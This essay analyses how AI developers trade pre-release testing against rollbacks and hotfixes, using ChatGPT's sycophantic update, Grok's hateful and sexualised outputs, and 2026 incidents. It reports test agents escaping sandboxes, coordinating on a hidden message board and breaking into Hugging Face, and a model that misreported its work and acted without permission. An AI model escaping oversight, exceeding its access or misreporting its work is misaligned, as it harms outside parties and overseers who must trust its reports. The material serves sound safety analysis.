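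This argument is weaker for an update to cars that are already in service. Waymo could have kept its existing software on the road while it tested the August 2025 release for longer. The delay would only have postponed the benefits of the new version. Stopped school buses are common enough to include in any test. Remote updates helped Waymo fix the fault, but they also let one faulty release spread across its fleet in a few weeks.

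Researchers do not appear to have studied whether remote updates changed the quality of cars before sale. Kalaignanam and colleagues compared ordinary recalls with the problems that new owners later reported. A similar study could follow models that gained remote updates in different years and count the faults in each new car before its first update. It would have to account for the amount of software in each model, because cars that can update themselves tend to have more software that can fail. For robotaxis, researchers would need company records of how long each release was tested and which known faults were left in it.

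## ChatGPT's rollback and Grok's quick fixes

Companies rarely reveal how they tested a release that went wrong, but OpenAI did for one ChatGPT update. In late April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

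### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers. The model then writes its own answers, which OpenAI's system scores. These scores, called reward signals, measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

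For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose the older signals give an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the new signal gives them 5 and 9. If the new signal counts for 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

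OpenAI believes something like this happened when it combined several changes that each looked good separately but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that OpenAI added complexity to its training faster than it expanded its tests.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on large sets of questions and with a small number of ordinary users, and both checks gave good results. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced staff chatted with the model, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

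OpenAI then had to choose whether to trust the good scores or its testers' doubts. It released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considers that decision the biggest mistake in the episode.

The choice shows how the option of a rollback could weaken prevention even when a company tests a great deal. Suppose a good update is worth $10 million to a developer, and the testers' doubts suggest a 20% chance that this one is bad. If a rollback limits the cost of a bad update to $20 million, releasing it gains $4 million on average. If the developer couldn't reverse the update and a bad one would cost $190 million, releasing it would lose $30 million on average, so the developer would hold it back and investigate. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether being able to roll back the update affected its decision.

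OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and monitored use of the new version over the weekend. Late on Sunday night, it edited the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Lambert says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days and describes the public backlash as huge.

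The rollback removed the flattery, but it also removed other changes in the same update that were meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data.

OpenAI then promised to change how it approves releases:

- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- Problems with deception, reliability, personality or made-up facts could block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial had gone well.
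- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

Most of these measures are preventive, so here a failure and its repair led OpenAI to promise more testing. The company published the list on May 2, days after the rollback, so it describes what OpenAI intended to do.

### Whether a few days of harm justified more testing

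A sceptic could say that OpenAI overreacted. One of the five updates was bad, and it lasted half a week. If OpenAI had delayed each update by two more weeks, users would have spent ten weeks with older and probably worse models to avoid a few days with a flattering one. OpenAI says its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone. Lambert praises OpenAI's response and finds it "impressive", in some ways, that such failures don't happen more often, given how little the companies can measure.

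But a rollback changes only the model's future answers, so it does nothing for someone who has already quit a job or ended a marriage on the advice of an earlier one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the update. If 250 million people used the flattering version, and it led one in 100,000 of them to make a seriously harmful decision, the rollback would have come too late for 2,500 people. The true number could be far lower or higher. OpenAI gave no estimate, but it admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

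The sceptic has a good case against long delays, which leave every user somewhat worse off, but a much weaker one against adding a test for flattery, because a test costs about the same to build and run however many people use the model. Suppose the test costs $200,000 per update, one update in five has a flattery fault, the test catches half of these faults, and an uncaught fault does an average of one cent of harm per user before the rollback. With 50 million users, the test prevents $50,000 of harm per update on average, which is less than it costs. With 500 million, it prevents $500,000, which is more than it costs. A large user base lowers the cost per user of a one-off test as well as the cost per user of distributing a fix, as with software patches.

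Even with 500 million users, a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm saves just $50,000 and will skip the test.

### Grok's unauthorised instruction, May 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to people on Musk's social network X. Its failures can therefore hurt people who never used it.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus … was 'unauthorized'* (2025) describes such replies to questions about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. A computer scientist got one after posting a dog show photo and asking whether it was true.

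The company reversed the change the same day, and the replies had apparently stopped spreading by Thursday. It explained itself late that day, nearly two days after the change. The pressure came mainly from users and commentators. The reports include examples of the replies but no count, so the scale of the harm is unknown.

xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but someone had got around it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) notes.

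The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's prompts and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. The checks are a form of prevention, while the team would respond to failures after they happened. None of these measures involved testing how Grok behaved under a new prompt before releasing it to the public.

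### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted stereotypes about Jews. It also accused a woman of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, based on a screenshot from a video that was apparently four years old. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces the behaviour to a weekend update with instructions for Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

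xAI removed that instruction on Tuesday, July 8, and Grok stopped posting text that afternoon. The company also began deleting posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's later explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions. It was live for 16 hours.

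Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, called the update dangerous. As in May, the reports quote many posts but don't estimate how many there were or how many people saw them.

xAI said it had removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. The reorganisation may have prevented some later faults, but the company does not appear to have announced a new test for hateful replies. It released its next model, Grok 4, within days of the incident.

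The July failure also showed that the measures promised in May had not worked as intended. Willison found that one of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history, so the public could not have reviewed it. He attributed the gap to xAI publishing prompts by hand, and suggested publishing them automatically whenever they changed.

*Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that xAI, while still deleting posts, credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems and update the model quickly. In this, xAI resembles the software vendors that let their users find the bugs. The statement suggests that xAI valued finding faults after release, but a short public statement during a crisis is poor evidence of how much it tested beforehand.

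### Sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photos of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Interest grew sharply on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

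For the *New York Times*, they used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked some of the results by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million (about 200,000 a day), contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The CCDH extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images to a total of 4.6 million, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Its count was higher partly because it included men and children and covered two more days. Its definition also included swimwear, so some images were milder than others.

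The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample. Because of sampling error alone, the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging who was a child add further uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives 23,000 as a minimum, but the sample cannot support this because the true total could be lower.

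Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that governments around the world had already protested by January 6. On January 8, more than a week after the surge began, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. The number of images fell a lot, but Futurism points out that paying users could still generate images that undressed people, and that Grok's website still produced such images for free.

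About a week later, X said Grok's account would stop altering photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok would also stop making such images of real people in places where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not apply to private use of Grok's app and website.

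IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform in June. xAI may have failed to remove old images, allowed new ones, or both.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January, and the European Commission opened one too. The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still issuing updates on its investigation in October. A European ban on AI tools that undress people in photos took effect in the first week of December 2026, almost a year after the surge. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new ban or should have enforced the law it already had.

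In January, X announced limits on use and promised to remove illegal or non-consensual images. The measures did not include testing image tools before release. Such a test would have been easy, since a tester could have uploaded a photo and asked Grok to undress the person in it.

### What a hotfix leaves unchanged

The two companies used several kinds of quick fix, and most of them left the model itself alone.

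| Fix | Example | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | ChatGPT in April 2025, Grok in May and July 2025 | The tendencies the model learned in training |
| Blocking bad outputs | Grok's hate speech in July 2025 | The model still produces them, and some may get through |
| Limiting who can use a feature | Grok's images on January 8, 2026 | The feature works as before for everyone who still has access |
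| Banning a type of request | Grok's bikini images in mid-January 2026 | Similar requests, and other products that use the model |
| Switching a feature off | Grok's text replies in July 2025 | The fault, which returns with the feature unless someone repairs it |

Editing the system prompt works better when the prompt caused the problem than when the model's weights did. In May 2025, xAI only had to remove the instruction about South Africa. After the July incident, Maginative reports, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected a later model to do much better.

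A rollback replaces the weights, so it removes anything the faulty version learned, but it works only if an earlier version was better. OpenAI had a good version of GPT-4o to return to, but an earlier Grok with the same background training might have had the same problem.

Retraining also changes the weights, but *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) argues that a patch made through training can hide a failure without removing it.

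### The cost of a small patch

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tests a fix that falls between editing the prompt and retraining the model. The patch adds 50 "virtual tokens" to the start of every request. Each is a list of numbers that works like a word in a prompt but is learned through training rather than written by a person. The model's weights stay the same, so deleting the patch restores the original behaviour.

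To make a patch, they first collect answers from a safer model and train the 50 tokens so that the faulty model imitates those answers. They then train the tokens on pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, so that the model favours the safe one. The first stage keeps the writing fluent, and the second produces most of the safety improvement.

Training a patch for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, took about 1.7 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Retraining the model to be less toxic had taken about 96 GPU-hours. The patch was 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for a complete new model.

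This comparison may understate how long patching takes. The patch learned from the retrained model's answers, so the 96 hours of retraining had to come first. A company can avoid this if it already has another safe model, and Arif and colleagues found that one from a different family worked about as well. Most of the reduction in time also seems to come from using fewer examples, 1,079 instead of 24,576. When they trained a standard add-on to the weights on the same 1,079 examples, it took 2.3 hours and reduced toxicity slightly more than the patch did.

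At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the patch cost about $3 and the retraining about $190, both small sums for a large company. For models this small, the main expense is paying staff to find the fault, collect the examples and check the result. The models behind ChatGPT and Grok probably cost far more to retrain, so a patch could save their makers much more.

The patch worked well on the fault it targeted. Arif and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language and collected 25 answers to each. The unpatched model gave at least one toxic answer to 99% of the prompts, and the patched model to 12.5%. On a different set of prompts, the patch cut the rate from 84% to 6%. It was less successful on Llama 3, where it cut the rate on the original prompts from 98% to 46%.

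They also tried telling the models to "Generate safe responses", but Llama 2 still gave a toxic answer to 83% of the prompts. In a separate test on harmful requests, Mistral, another open-weight model, answered 57% unsafely with a written instruction and none with the patch, compared with 70% without either. These results support Musk's complaint about fixing Grok with a prompt, although the models tested are much smaller than Grok and xAI's instructions were surely longer.

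The patch did not fix faults it had not been trained on. A patch against toxic language left Llama 2 with slightly more gender bias than before. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity patch with a bias patch, every prompt again produced a toxic answer. Their best method for combining the fixes was to train one patch on both faults in turn while reinforcing its training on the first. With this method, 43% of prompts produced a toxic answer after the first round of training and 58% after the second.

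Repairing one fault can therefore undo part of an earlier repair, so the cost of each new fix should include retesting the old ones. A developer that budgets only for the 1.7 hours will underestimate the cost of repair. The patches also made the models' writing somewhat less fluent by the usual automated measure.

### How much to spend on finding faults

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves that a developer who repeatedly tests and repairs an AI system will eventually block every attack on a fixed, finite list if three conditions hold: testing always has some chance of finding each remaining attack, each repair works, and later updates don't undo it. xAI's July explanation describes a failure of the third condition, in which an update brought back instructions the company had stopped using.

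How long this takes depends heavily on how much each repair covers. Suppose 1,000 different requests can make a model misbehave, and each test tries one at random. If each repair blocks only the request that the tester found, blocking them all takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the requests fall into ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 29. A repair that blocks bikinis but not leotards is much closer to the first case.

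New features also make new attacks possible, so a developer may eventually block each attack and still have some unblocked at any given time.

The second half of the paper concerns money. A developer pays to find faults before attackers do, at a rate m, and to repair them after a successful attack, at a rate μ. The attacker sees both rates and decides how hard to search. If θ measures how attractive the target is, the chance that an attack succeeds is

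1 − √(m·μ/θ),

and it falls to zero once m·μ reaches θ. At that point attackers give up, because they would probably lose the race to find a fault or would soon lose access if they won. The developer can get there with better testing, faster repair or both.

The developer may decide not to stop all attacks. In the paper's example, where each unit of m costs 1.5 and each unit of μ costs 2, stopping them all would cost the developer 3.43. Its cheapest plan costs 3.03, including losses, and leaves attackers a one-in-three chance of success.

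The table shows what happens in this example when repair gets cheaper.

| Cost per unit of repair | Rate of finding faults (m) | Rate of repair (μ) | Chance of a successful attack | Average time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 |

The developer gets a baseline rate of 1 for free, so its spending on finding faults falls from 0.50 to 0.13. Cheaper repair alone crowds out almost three-quarters of that spending. Yet attacks succeed as often as before and end sooner, so the developer is better off.

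The chance of success stays the same because faster repair leaves attackers less to gain from breaking in, so they search less, which offsets the weaker testing. Accidental faults involve no attacker, so faster repair doesn't make them less likely. If faults in the example appeared at a fixed rate, the same cut in testing would raise the chance of a failure from 33% to 38%. ChatGPT's flattery was accidental, so under the model, OpenAI has little reason to test less.

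Grok's images are closer to an attack because users set out to make them. But the attackers in the model gain more the longer a weakness stays open, whereas someone who wanted one image of a classmate got it with a single request. The model also measures harm by how long an attack lasts, but copies of that image may circulate for years after X blocks such requests. It also counts only the developer's losses, not the classmate's.

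### Comparing OpenAI and xAI

Both companies could edit a prompt within hours and turn features off for everyone. xAI was faster in its first two incidents. It reversed the May instruction the same day and stopped the July posts after 16 hours, while OpenAI took more than two days to edit its prompt and longer to complete the rollback. But OpenAI followed its repair with detailed plans for better testing, and xAI had two more serious failures within eight months of its May repair. Fast repair is therefore a poor sign of how much a company will do to prevent the next failure.

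This may be partly because the two failures hurt different people. ChatGPT's flattery made the product worse for its own users, who complained and could switch to a competitor. Grok's image users got what they asked for, and the harm fell on the people in the photos. X may have gained from the surge. Its head of product said on January 6 that the site had just recorded its highest engagement ever, although he didn't mention the images. A company in that position has less reason to prevent the harm or repair it quickly, which fits X's slow and partial response.

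The companies also differed in what they counted as a fault. OpenAI's published principles already prohibited sycophancy, so the April update failed by the company's own standard. xAI told Grok to be less cautious about politically incorrect claims, and Musk helped to popularise the bikini images. More testing helps only if the company will act on the results.

Two companies are too few to show that any of these differences caused the outcome. The companies also differed in products, managers and numbers of users. Grok's three failures had different causes, so they don't show one fault returning because of a weak fix. xAI published much less about its tests than OpenAI did, so it may have added tests that outsiders don't know about.

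The evidence on OpenAI is also weaker than it looks. It comes from the company's own account of its plans, and people have since sued OpenAI over harmful conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI might have tested for flattery from the start if it had been unable to withdraw a model, and keeping every promise since then wouldn't rule that out. Outsiders can't judge the new rules without knowing which later updates OpenAI delayed or cancelled because of them.

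## OpenAI's 2026 incidents, training pauses and cancelled release

OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026, seventeen months after the ChatGPT update that flattered users. By then, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI had paused parts of its training twice. It described its response in some detail, so the episode is useful evidence of how a leading developer approaches prevention after a serious failure.

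### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own by running code and using other software. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents got online anyway and exchanged messages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

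All of this happened in testing. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The models ran with weaker safeguards than the versions customers use because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities.

The incident is hard to fit into a division between prevention before release and repair afterwards, because testing is a form of prevention and here the test caused the harm. Delaying a release doesn't protect outsiders if the model can reach them during testing.

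OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The June alert in this table comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the rest comes from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
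| July 5–8 | After an outage, the security team closes a known weakness and rebuilds the affected service, which also erases the message board |
| July 8 | With the service running again, agents set up a new message board |
| July 10–12 | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
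| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

In early July, the security team's quick fix got a broken service working again but, as a side effect, erased the messages that would have shown why it broke. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Testing resumed, and the break-in followed within days.

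OpenAI also had a preventive tool that it did not use on this test. In many training runs, it already monitored the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might have done less, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

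The choice of tasks mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing the tasks that looked impossible would have taken little effort, although a test of a model's limits has to include some very hard tasks.

### The August pause and new safety rules

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes stronger isolation for risky work and wider monitoring. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can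 establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The break-in was only one reason for these changes. On August 7 OpenAI had determined that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the incident, might have "Critical" hacking abilities under its safety policy. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI might therefore have paused that month even if its agents had never left the sandbox.

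Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it would not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so it was a bad time for OpenAI to risk losing sales and investors' interest through a delay.

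### The September disclosures

According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two related models later that month. In late September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed more incidents. Agents had posted online 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to break into other sites.

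On September 26, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by advanced models. The figure came from unnamed sources, who said it could grow much larger.

The total partly reflects how much the companies test, since a company that tested less would have fewer incidents to report. They conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, some designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one set of adversarial tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, on tasks it could not solve without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. Some of the cases under investigation happened in the real world, but most are not known to have caused harm there. The count also includes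 failed attempts, so it is a poor measure of how often released products go wrong.

OpenAI said it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had more safeguards and better alignment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

A review on this scale could take a lot of staff time. If people spent 15 minutes on each of 20,000 incidents, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person. At two hours each, it would take 20 people a year. AI tools can do much of the sorting, but deciding why a model misbehaved probably still requires the people who would otherwise design the next tests. Diverting them from that work is the danger in the firefighting model. Altman's remark could reflect a shortage of these people, though a review can also be slow because it is thorough.

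### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

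Cancelling the release was prevention, since OpenAI gave up revenue from a model that was nearly ready to sell. In 2025 it had released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. In 2026 it could again have released a model, monitored it and rolled it back, but it chose not to. Its new alignment tests may explain the difference, but so may the type of fault, because an agent with access to someone's files and accounts can do damage that a rollback won't undo.

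OpenAI also gave up less by cancelling GPT-6.1 than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks and GPT-6.1 would mostly have replaced it. Having a good older version makes it easier both to roll back a bad update and to cancel one before release. A developer in this position can be more cautious than one whose current model is far behind its competitors'.

OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision to stop GPT-6.1. But he warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place, like a patch that only hides a failure. He wanted independent oversight because the decision to stop had depended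 entirely on the company.

### What happened to prevention

OpenAI appears to have increased prevention after the break-in, but most of the evidence is its own description.

| Subject | What OpenAI said or did | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Moved people to security, safety and alignment | Weak, because it gave no numbers |
| Computing power | Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers | Moderate, as a company estimate that varies widely between tasks |
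| Training | Paused for two weeks, held back its largest run, then announced another pause in September | Moderate, because outsiders rely on the company for the dates and extent |
| Release requirements | Required Astra to undergo alignment tests before wider use inside the company | Weak without the pass mark and results |
| Delay | Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Strong, because anyone can see that it did not come out |

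The requirement for alignment tests comes from *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), an article by OpenAI's head of global affairs.

OpenAI's 20% estimate applies only to the activity it monitors. If that activity uses 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring adds 6%. The 20% figure is easy to misread, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) compares it to using a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to police other models. Monitoring is still a large continuing expense, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass it on directly to customers.

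Repair was expensive too. Forlini reports outside estimates that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. They leave out the work of OpenAI's staff and advisers and the delayed research.

OpenAI says the changes delayed its frontier research, which suggests that much of the time and computing power they took would otherwise have gone to building more capable models. After the break-in, OpenAI also paused a large amount of research that let models run code or use the internet, then moved it in stages to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, so the pause had apparently delayed some of that work too.

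After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks the computer systems around it. It found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had already built these protections for its customers but left them out of an internal test. More spending on new safeguards would not have fixed this poor coverage.

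None of this settles whether the ability to repair failures had weakened prevention before July. OpenAI may have left the test unmonitored because it expected to be able to shut the test down if something went wrong, or simply because it trusted the sandbox.

### Whether visible failures lead to more safety

If failures make companies spend more on prevention, stopping small failures could reduce that spending. People in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, debated an argument like this in 2026.

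The argument starts from the same premise as the earlier models, that a company buys safety work only while the work pays for itself. If a charity pays for work that the company would have bought anyway, the company can buy less, and the total amount of safety work hardly changes.

It adds that visible failures make companies, governments and the public more worried, and so more willing to pay for safety. Work that only suppresses visible failures reduces that worry, so companies put less effort into safety themselves. In that case, donors would do better to fund ambitious research that companies would not pay for, or campaigns for stronger laws.

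Suppose a company's yearly safety budget rises by $10 million after each visible failure and falls by $20 million a year as attention fades. The budget is therefore steady at two failures a year. Suppose also that this happens at $40 million, and that doubling the budget halves failures. Outsiders then give the company a free filter that halves failures at any budget. With only one failure in the first year, the company cuts its budget to $30 million. After three years the budget is close to $20 million and failures are back to almost two a year. The filter has saved the company money without making its users safer. If the filter works only on visible failures, users are worse off, because the smaller budget leaves more hidden faults.

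OpenAI's response to the break-in partly supports the argument. The company increased monitoring, paused training and publicly backed stricter rules. But Astra's abilities also contributed to the pause, and Lehane says the recent jump in what models can do led OpenAI to support some California bills it had not previously endorsed. Companies may become more careful because their models are more powerful, even without a public failure.

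The argument also depends on companies noticing failures, so they can learn from them, and on the public hearing about failures, so it can react. OpenAI staff saw warning signs in May and June without recognising how serious they were, and Hugging Face was the first to make the break-in public. Had Hugging Face missed it, OpenAI might still have traced the activity after its July 19 alert, but it would have been under less pressure to tell anyone. According to Mills's sources, many of the incidents under review in September had not become public.

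OpenAI described a better outcome in July 2026. During limited internal use of a model built to work for very long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their tests had missed. They paused access, built new tests from what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. The failure led to more prevention with little apparent harm, because OpenAI had kept the trial small and watched it closely.

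Monitoring is therefore an important exception to the argument. It can reduce the harm from a failure while making the failure more visible to the company, so it doesn't have to weaken the incentive for prevention. Reporting rules can make failures more visible to outsiders too. Lehane says companies should have to notify an organisation promptly if their models get past its security controls without permission and gain significant access to its protected systems. Such a rule would make more failures public without allowing more to happen.

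The argument also holds only if failures are survivable. By its own terms, it applies only until AI systems could take control from people. After that, an inadequate safeguard may lead to a disaster instead of a warning. Nobody knows when that point will come. If a company expects ten more serious failures before it improves, and each has a 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is almost 10%. Even a modest failure can badly harm its victims, and safety work done a month later does not help them.

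The argument is most convincing for minor failures that people can see and reverse, such as a rude chatbot reply. It is a bad reason to leave a known security weakness open. It is more useful to donors choosing between projects than to a developer deciding how carefully to test.

### How the cost of delay shortens the wait

A developer that knows its model is dangerous must still decide how long to hold it back. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this decision for an AI that can help people both fix software flaws and exploit them.

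The game has three players: a laboratory, a defender who maintains software, and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and commits to a waiting period of W weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker must use the previous one until the period ends. The laboratory can also release the model to both at once (W = 0) or withhold it from both.

Each week, the defender and the attacker attempt one step each, and a better model raises the chance that a step succeeds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, or study a patch the defender has shipped. The damage grows as long as the attacker can use the flaw on unpatched machines.

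Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly chances of success for several real models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its more capable successor, Mythos Preview, their estimates imply these average times for a single flaw:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

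If the attacker and the defender get the new model at the same time, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0. If the defender gets it first, the patch can come out before the attack is ready. These figures assume that the waiting period is long enough and that the attacker finds the flaw independently.

The full game gives the same result. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best waiting period in the main case, with two flaws, is 24 weeks. Waiting that long reduces the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 with an immediate public release. Across all the model upgrades studied, an early release to defenders was best in 80% to 95% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

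Waiting also costs the laboratory money. It chooses W to maximize

u(W) − c·W,

where u(W) is the defender's welfare and c is the cost of each week's delay. It keeps waiting as long as another week adds more than c to the defender's welfare. Later weeks eventually add less, because the defender has already fixed more of the flaws, so a higher c leads to a shorter wait.

In an invented example, each week of waiting adds 0.25 to the defender's welfare for the first eight weeks, 0.12 for the next eight, 0.065 for the eight after that, and nothing from then on.

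| Cost of each week's delay | Weeks the laboratory waits | Total gain to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24 | 3.48 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 2.96 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

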